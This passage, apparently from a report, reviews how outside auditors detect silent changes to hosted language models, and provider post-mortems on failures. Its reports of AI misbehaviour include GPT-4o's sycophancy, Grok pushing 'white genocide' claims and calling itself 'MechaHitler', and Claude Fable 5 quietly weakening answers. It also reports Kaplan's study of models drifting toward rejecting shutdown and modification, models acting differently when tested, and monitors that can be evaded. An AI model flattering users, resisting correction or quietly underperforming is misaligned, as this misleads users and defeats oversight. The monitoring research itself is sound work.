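Shorter answers make the comparison cheaper. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a small set of letters, numbers or colours. Models favour different options, so one may pick 7 far more often than another. Miao and colleagues store 1,000 answers to each of five such questions, then collect 50 new answers to each and compare the tallies. They combine the results so that strong evidence from one question is not diluted by the other four.

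One study tested an audit method on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, comparing each model with itself as a null test and with every other model. For the four models whose costs were calculated, an audit of 250 requests cost between a third of a cent and five cents and reached the right decision more than 99.5 per cent of the time. But the study was looking for resellers that swap one whole model for another, which should be easier to spot than a small update. Altered settings could also make an unchanged model fail, and the test cannot distinguish a change in settings from a change in the model.

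### A few requests at the tipping point

In February 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for detecting small changes. It uses prompts they call border inputs, which produce the near-ties described earlier. Even a slight change in the weights can break such a tie.

To find border inputs, the customer sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first word. On most of the commercial endpoints tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests per border input. The customer then picks five border inputs and records 50 answers to each as a baseline. A later check needs only three answers to each, or 15 requests in all. If the model has changed, prompts that used to alternate between two first words tend to settle on one.

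A single border input would give too many false alarms, because three draws from an even two-way tie all agree a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses do. If the five inputs are independent, the probability that all three draws agree on every input by chance is roughly one in a thousand.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models that they had altered by known amounts. Given one altered and one unaltered model, B3IT gave the altered one the higher score about 90 per cent of the time. It did nearly as well on models fine-tuned for a single step on a single example. Hourly checks with B3IT would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The closest competing method that also uses only the model's text, a version of model equality testing, did almost as well at a cost of $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues had earlier estimated that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year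 where a provider returns log probabilities.

They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A change counted only if the score stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more, which filtered out brief disturbances. Together AI's changelog directly confirmed one of the eight, in which requests for one Mistral model were redirected to another with twice as many parameters. At these endpoints' prices, checking one endpoint every hour would cost an average of 52 cents a year.

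The method does not work on every endpoint. In a later search of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78 per cent. Two others hid the model's reasoning, so there was no first token to compare. The search also covered only endpoints that cost at most 50 cents per million tokens on average.

The insurer could run B3IT every hour and, when it detects a change, run its 2,000 claims to find out whether the change matters. If each claim takes 1,000 tokens and each answer 100, a full run costs about $8 at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used ($3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens). The insurer should also run the full set on a regular schedule, because border inputs are text fragments unrelated to insurance and may miss a change to the safety filter.

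### Testing the test with deliberate drift

None of these checks directly measures whether a model has become more willing to do harm. Kaplan built a test for that and calibrated it by creating drift of known strength. His single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed, and others have had little time to repeat the work since it was first posted on 18 October 2026.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest, such as whether a model turns down access or resources beyond what its task needs, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question had six paraphrases, which made 180 probes on each topic. He also used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. A separate model labelled each answer as aligned or not. Kaplan reviewed 20 replies and an AI assistant reviewed 60, and the model's labels matched theirs on 96 per cent of the answers that took a clear position.

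Kaplan used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. The drift came from fine-tuning on 6,000 medical questions. Some versions were trained only on correct advice, some only on subtly harmful advice, and others on mixtures with different shares of harmful advice. Kaplan compared each version with the one trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning.

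In the null test, which came first, each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every probe twice. On self-interest, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The smallest drift the test could detect with 80 per cent power was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and roughly 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, whose answers varied more. The 35 harmful requests were too few to detect drift smaller than 11 to 23 points.

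The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often each version gave the aligned answer on self-interest.

| Harmful share of training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The 75 per cent row is the striking one. With reasoning on, Kaplan could not distinguish this version from one trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. The medical answers followed the same pattern, with harmful advice on 2 per cent of new questions with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off. (The 4.7-point drop at the 25 per cent dose could be noise.)

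Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. At the 75 per cent dose, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced it from 21 points to 5, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off before it was finished. Kaplan found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in under 2 per cent of replies, which suggests that the model was rarely reaching a selfish conclusion and then covering it up. He offers two main explanations for why reasoning hides the drift. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Or reasoning may let the original safety training take effect again. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, which fits the first explanation, but that result is less certain.

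The gap at the 75 per cent dose is so much larger than the noise that it is unlikely to be chance. The exact dose at which drift becomes visible is less certain, because Kaplan did only one training run at each of 90, 95 and 99 per cent. Kaplan tested no closed models or real updates, so the experiment doesn't show that provider updates cause hidden drift. Nobody knows whether reasoning hides as much drift in larger models.

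Kaplan also found that the labelling model contributed only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise on self-interest, so extra questions improve the test more than a better judge would. A judge's biases largely cancel if it scores both versions in the same way, but not if the judge is a hosted model that its provider updates between March and October. The insurer should therefore keep every answer so that it can rescore the old and new ones with the same judge.

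### Changes that slip through

An overall score can hide a change in one kind of case. For example, the update that improved the insurer's overall accuracy also made the system refuse valid burst-pipe claims. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that training on harmful advice lowered the combined aligned rate across seven aspects of behaviour by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

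Separate scores help only if each is based on enough cases. The insurer's test set contains just 40 flood claims, and the model got 28 of them (70 per cent) right. If its accuracy on flood claims fell to 50 per cent, a comparison of two separate samples of 40 would miss the fall more than half the time. Pairing would help, but it would be better to add flood claims until they make up a much larger share of the test set than of the insurer's ordinary business.

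A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and its test answers would then be a poor guide to how it handles real claims.

Rare failures are hard to measure by any of these methods. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Suppose the insurer's model invents a policy clause in one letter in 1,000, and an update doubles that rate. To detect the change with the usual 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, the insurer would need about 23,500 claims in each of two independent runs, nearly twelve times its whole test set. At 1,000 claims a day, the insurer would send out one more invented clause each day, on average, because of the update.

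## How often do models change behind an unchanged name?

The best-known evidence that hosted models change comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). Chen and colleagues put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time, and found large differences between the versions.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

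Chen and colleagues gave each version eight tasks at a temperature of 0.1, which removes most of the randomness from the answers. The table shows some of the results.

| What the score counts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers correctly called prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
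| Programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| The same programs with the surrounding text removed | 52.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

The two models' scores often moved in opposite directions, and a small change in a score could hide many changed answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. Chance does not explain differences like these. GPT-3.5 changed 27 per cent of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, far more than the 2.8 and 7.0 per cent that changed in the repeat runs mentioned earlier.

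The result on prime numbers became famous in a more dramatic form. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Those figures came from the first version of the paper, which tested 500 numbers, all of them prime. By June, GPT-4 was calling almost every number composite, so it got nearly all of them wrong. The revised paper added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4 got nearly all of these right for the same reason. With 12 primes and 499 composites correct, the June version of GPT-4 scored 51.1 per cent, about the same as random guessing.

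Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) had raised this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tested 500 composite numbers of their own and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version could actually work out whether a number was prime. They described this as a change in the model's behaviour, not in its capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt), and found no evidence in the paper that GPT-4 had lost any capability.

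The March version's revised score of 84 per cent is weak evidence that it could test for primes, although it seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84 per cent, and the March version did make this check in its written reasoning.

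Another task in the revised paper, counting the "happy numbers" in a given range, is harder to dismiss. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) In March, GPT-4 got 27.0 per cent right when it answered directly and 83.6 per cent when told to work step by step. In June, it did not follow the same instruction and scored 35.2 per cent. It may still have had the ability, but a customer who kept the March prompt no longer got the higher accuracy.

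Narayanan and Kapoor still accept that GPT-4's behaviour changed, and software depends on that behaviour. The programs GPT-4 wrote were more often correct in June than in March, but it had begun to put formatting marks around them, so they no longer ran. When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, it complied 99.5 per cent of the time in March and 0.5 per cent in June, because it had started to capitalise the word. If the insurer's software looked for "[pay]" and received "[Pay]", it could reject every payment even though the model's judgement was as good as before.

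However, OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate, dated snapshots. The study therefore shows how much one update can change, but not how often a provider alters a model without changing its name. The three months between them may also have been unusually eventful. Chen and colleagues cite ChatLog, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found that most shifts on common benchmarks were below 5 per cent.

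### Tracking log probabilities

Counting a model's changes requires constant testing, which soon becomes expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues report this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* and propose a much cheaper method of detecting changes.

1. The monitor sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Most providers that return these values give between 5 and 20 of them.
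2. It repeats the request several times, because batching and rounding shift the values slightly, and averages the log probability of each token. If a token is missing from one list, the monitor gives it the lowest value on that list.
3. It does the same at a later date, takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and averages those differences.
4. It shuffles the replies between the two dates, as in model equality testing, to check whether chance could explain the result.

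The distance in step 3 is

S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

where n is the number of tokens, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i at the two dates.

The example claim from earlier shows why this works with so few requests. In March, the model gave "pay", "refuse" and "refer" probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent, which are log probabilities of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. If the October averages are −0.46, −1.31 and −2.30, the differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.11, so S is about 0.09. The probability of "pay" has then fallen only to 63 per cent. The insurer would need about 2,900 answers from each month to detect that change by counting verdicts. With log probabilities, it can detect the change as soon as the averages are steady enough, which may take only a handful of replies.

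The prompt does not have to be about insurance, because fine-tuning and quantisation usually change nearly all of a model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues found that prompts of about 33 tokens worked only slightly better than the letter "x".

They compared the method with two alternatives on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made each version by fine-tuning a model, adding random noise to its weights, or deleting some of its weights. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

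| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the overall score does not establish that log probability tracking is more accurate than the algebra test. But log probability tracking is over 2,000 times cheaper and did much better on small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, whereas the algebra test needed one in 16 and model equality testing needed half. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

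Log probability tracking has several limitations. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A change that makes answers shorter may not affect the first token, so tracking could miss it. A provider could also recognise the monitor's requests and treat them differently, though Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation would outweigh the benefit.

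### Changes at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used the method to check 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. At each endpoint, they compared 24 consecutive replies with the next 24. They usually could not confirm a change, so they set a high threshold and counted one only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. When S is 1.0, the probabilities of the listed tokens have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The insurer's shift from 66.5 to 63 per cent would have been far too small to count.

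They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, "years watched" adds together the time for all of a provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Years watched | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
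| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All ten | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The published weights stay the same, but a company that hosts such a model can quantise it, alter the serving stack or swap in another model.

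The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Premise 2 of the argument looks sound for these endpoints at least, since a customer who asked directly could not find out what had happened.

The count of 37 could be too low or too high. The high threshold must have excluded smaller changes, but two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, and one at Chutes was probably a superficial change in how the software displayed tokens. The rates for individual providers are even less certain, because the average endpoint was observed for less than three months and Crusoe's rate is based on one event.

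The study detected no changes in OpenAI's endpoints, which is reassuring but does not prove that its models never change. If each endpoint changed 0.4 times a year, the study would still have had about a 6 per cent chance of detecting none. The table does not include Anthropic or Google.

The overall rate is close to one change per endpoint per year. If that rate is constant, the chance of at least one change within six months is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. The chance would be 67 per cent at Fireworks's rate, and about 12 per cent at the combined rate for OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which had three changes in 11.3 years of observation. Assuming a constant rate is a simplification, since one Nebius endpoint changed three times between August and October.

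Change was also common in other surveys, which measured it differently. The 23-day B3IT survey described earlier found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. Chauvin and colleagues report that, before chatbots were widespread, Chen's team found significant shifts in a third of the commercial machine-learning services they tested.

None of these figures separates replacing the model behind a name from changing how the same model is served. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls the first "product drift" and the second "version drift". Provider records sometimes show how often replacements happen. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat available since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of its model. OpenAI released three new versions under its chat-latest alias in the fifteen weeks to 7 October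 2026. An insurer that uses an alias like these should expect several replacements a year, so the 39 per cent figure would be far too low.

### Leading closed models, months apart

Researchers have also repeated behavioural tests on closed models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages users who are losing touch with reality. An open model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user drawn to strange ideas. Each conversation lasted 20 turns and began with one of 14 prompts, such as a claim that everyday noises contain secret messages. GPT-5 graded the replies for four harmful behaviours, including flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including disagreement and advice to seek help.

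In mid-August 2025, the ChatGPT-5 model that developers access as gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In early October, under the same name, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar order of magnitude. Two research assistants who also graded the October conversations found a smaller margin, with average scores of 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful.

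Differences between the two tests could in principle explain the reversal. Kirgis and colleagues took the August results from Spiral-Bench, a public benchmark created by one of their co-authors, and kept only the 14 prompts used in their own test. The simulated user, Kimi K2, may also have changed between the tests. It is an open-weight model that they reached through OpenRouter, and hosted open-weight models accounted for most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues found. A slightly more stubborn simulated user could change the course of a 20-turn conversation.

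But ChatGPT-4o, tested the same way, scored similarly in both months. A change in the simulated user or the grading should have affected its scores too, so an update to the ChatGPT-5 model is the most likely explanation. The size of the change is uncertain because each test had only 14 conversations.

Kirgis and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the deployed model can change the next day. OpenAI describes gpt-5-chat-latest as an alias for whatever version ChatGPT is using, so customers had reason to expect changes, and the change in question made the model safer.

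A change is more worrying when it happens under a name that the provider calls fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) compared the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to moral dilemmas in June and August 2026. Anthropic documents that model ID as a snapshot. At the low reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning fell from 279 characters to none. With reasoning off, the model's tendency to favour an option because of its position on the page roughly halved, while a bias related to the wording of the question did not change. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care.

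Huang found no notice of these changes and could not identify the cause. The estimate that the bias halved is imprecise because it comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, although two larger comparisons showed similar falls. The requests also went through client software that adds its own text, but that text was identical in both months apart from dates and version numbers. Other Claude models were steadier. Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer to 97.5 per cent of identical prompts four weeks apart, and Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8 per cent two weeks apart.

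Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring found no change in OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. But *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the same snapshot behaved differently in June 2026 than in May. The experiment used the model as an evaluator and measured how strongly its judgements influenced an AI agent's preferences. The average strength was 1.18 over eight runs in May and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that only a silent update could plausibly explain this. The difference is too large to be chance, but a fault in the experiment's own software might also produce eight exact zeros, for example if it could no longer read the evaluator's scores.

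A model's ordinary inconsistency is easily mistaken for an update. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent a model the same 100 ranking requests 24 hours apart and got the same ranking only 78 times. At first they called this "overnight drift". They then repeated the requests several times within each of two days and found that typical agreement was almost the same within a day (80.5 per cent) as between days (80.0 per cent).

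*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) includes this kind of null test and finds that every chatbot's scores varied more from one day to the next than between two runs on the same day. But the chatbots could search the web, so new reporting about the president may have changed their answers even if the models stayed the same.

Other long-term studies compare models that developers openly release as different versions. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Naser that traced moral values across released versions of 14 models. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive generations of each of four open model families and found that scores on tests of trustworthiness shifted more than they would have without drift. These studies show what may happen when the insurer's alias moves to a new generation, but they do not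 measure how often such moves happen.

### How often are the changes harmful?

No study measures how often a leading closed model changes for the worse, which is the number the insurer most needs. Chauvin and colleagues counted changes but did not measure whether they did harm, and most of the changes were on open models. Kirgis and colleagues measured behaviour, as did Huang, but only for a few models at two dates. Their cases cannot be turned into a rate, because researchers who repeat a test and find no change are less likely to publish.

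Suppose the insurer's model changes once a year on average. If one change in five makes its decisions worse, the chance of at least one harmful change within six months is about 10 per cent. If half of the changes make its decisions worse, the chance is about 22 per cent. Nobody outside the providers has the data to say which figure is closer.

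## Who noticed when changes went wrong?

When a change to a model goes badly wrong, the provider sometimes publishes an explanation, often called a post-mortem. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the company behind Grok) explained eleven changes they made between February 2025 and June 2026. Outside monitoring can detect that a model has changed, but only the company can say what it altered, which checks the change had passed and who reported the problem.

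### GPT-4o and the flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of training changes.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66, if the main signal counts for 80 per cent, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65,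 if the two signals count equally. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested by itself.

In OpenAI's review, the update scored well on fixed sets of test questions, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI went with the good test results and released the update.

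The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. An insurer that judged its claims model by customer satisfaction would have the same problem, since a model that approved every claim would score best.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched usage and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

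Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to its testers. This seems sensible, but the case for it is weaker than it looks because OpenAI does not say how often testers have the same feeling about updates that turn out fine. If they have it about every second update, it does little to identify the bad ones.

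### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

The three faults in Anthropic's serving stack described earlier (misrouted requests, stray characters and a compiler error) overlapped in August and September 2025. Misrouting came first, on 5 August, and affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unexpectedly misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, misrouting affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

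Even a low misrouting rate per request can affect many people. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. At a constant rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have the same chance of this happening. Customers who reached the model through other companies were mostly unaffected, with misrouting peaking at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Two deployers using Sonnet 4 in the same week could therefore disagree about whether anything was wrong with it.

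Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and releases them to a small group first. Its evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still give a final answer that passes.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual ones and did not open an investigation until late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules protected users by limiting which conversations engineers could read, but this also made the faults harder to reproduce.

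The insurer's nightly test would also have missed the early misrouting. At a misrouting rate of 0.8 per cent, about 16 of its 2,000 test claims would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the model had decided all 16 wrongly, the loss would have been within the 17 claims that chance can produce. At 16 per cent, about 320 claims would have gone to the wrong servers. If one in ten of those had changed from right to wrong, the 32 new errors would have exceeded the range expected by chance, but only if the test had run during an hour when misrouting was that high.

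Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and adding a test for unexpected characters. It also decided to run quality checks continuously on its live servers. Live checks matter for a routing fault because a test on a correctly configured server cannot show that customers' requests are going elsewhere.

### Claude Code, six months later

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related tools. The API was unaffected, so an insurer that used it to send claims to the model would not have noticed a difference.

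Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, when it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits. A dialog box in the product explained the change to users, who could still choose high effort. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, a Fortune article (Goldman, 2026), is therefore wrong to include this change among those that Anthropic rolled out "quietly" in Claude Code.

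Users soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the lower default, and Anthropic restored the higher one on 7 April. Some of those people may have preferred the speed. Others may have been told about the change and been able to reverse it, but not connected it with the worse answers they were getting.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so the model can refer to it later in a session. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, Anthropic wanted the software to delete old reasoning once, but the bug made it do so again at every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

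This change had passed human and automated reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Given enough of the surrounding code, the reviewer found the bug when running on the newer Claude Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. So automated checks can improve, and their current gaps may close. But Anthropic already knew the code was faulty when it chose it for the test, and it does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

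The third change, made on 16 April, was an instruction in the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and usually no more than 100 in the final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. The complaints led engineers to run a broader set of automated evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

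Anthropic again had trouble telling the first complaints from normal variation, but this time it could immediately rule out a fault in the API or the software that runs the models. The checks it added in 2025 may have helped, although it does not say so. It says the repairs were possible because users sent reports or posted reproducible examples. It has since promised to test every edit to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, to release riskier changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

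### Grok's instructions

All three of xAI's incidents in 2025 involved the instructions given to Grok, its chatbot on X. In February, users discovered a line in the system prompt that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could read the line directly, without inferring it from Grok's answers, because xAI left the prompt open. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said in posts quoted by Fortune (2025) that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. The Decoder (2025) reported on 23 February that xAI had reversed the change after users complained.

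Someone changed Grok's prompt again at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Gizmodo reported that Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for code, and to stop employees from editing them without review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also planned a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that its automated systems missed. In effect, the company accepted premises 3 and 4 of the argument for oversight, at least for its own chatbot.

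Less than two months later, on 7 July at about 11 p.m., an update to the code around Grok brought back old instructions. Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying it observed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off at about 3 p.m., so at least three hours passed between the first observation and the shutdown.

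xAI then removed the old code and published the new system prompt. Publication had already been one of its remedies in May. It helps when somebody edits the published text, as in February, but it is a weaker protection when other software adds instructions of its own.

### Claude Fable 5's invisible safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic disclosed on page 13 that the model would give weaker help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, and that users would not see when this happened. This shows that a provider can deliberately change some answers without leaving any sign in them, although it was not a case of behavioural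 drift, because the safeguard was there from the first day.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction) and a small amount of extra fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent only an average amount of traffic, about 30 per cent or more of their requests would have received weaker answers. They probably sent much more than average, so the share was probably lower, but the 0.03 per cent figure is still a poor guide to how much the safeguard affected them.

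Press reports differed on what Anthropic had hidden. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 quietly sent requests to a lesser model and that Anthropic had not documented this. The original system card contradicts both claims. Fable 5 sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training another model on its answers), to Claude Opus 4.8, but users were told each time. Fable 5 did answer requests about frontier model development itself, but a safeguard made those answers worse. Goldman describes this difference correctly. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records in a changelog entry of 11 June that Anthropic had replaced the safeguard, and a later section confirms that the safeguard's first version modified the model's capabilities while the model was running.

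Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one. They can send many versions of a forbidden request, see which ones trigger it and learn how to get around it. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards therefore have to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could be narrower, with very few false alarms, and Anthropic could release the model sooner.

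The visible safeguards suggest that this trade-off was real. A reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was moved to the weaker model. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of sessions stayed with Fable 5 throughout, so several per cent may not have. That would be far above 0.03 per cent, though the two figures measure different things and cover different subjects.

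Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology, and suspected that it wanted to protect its lead over competitors. Other critics feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model fairly. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on building training software might publish a low score without knowing that Anthropic had lowered it.

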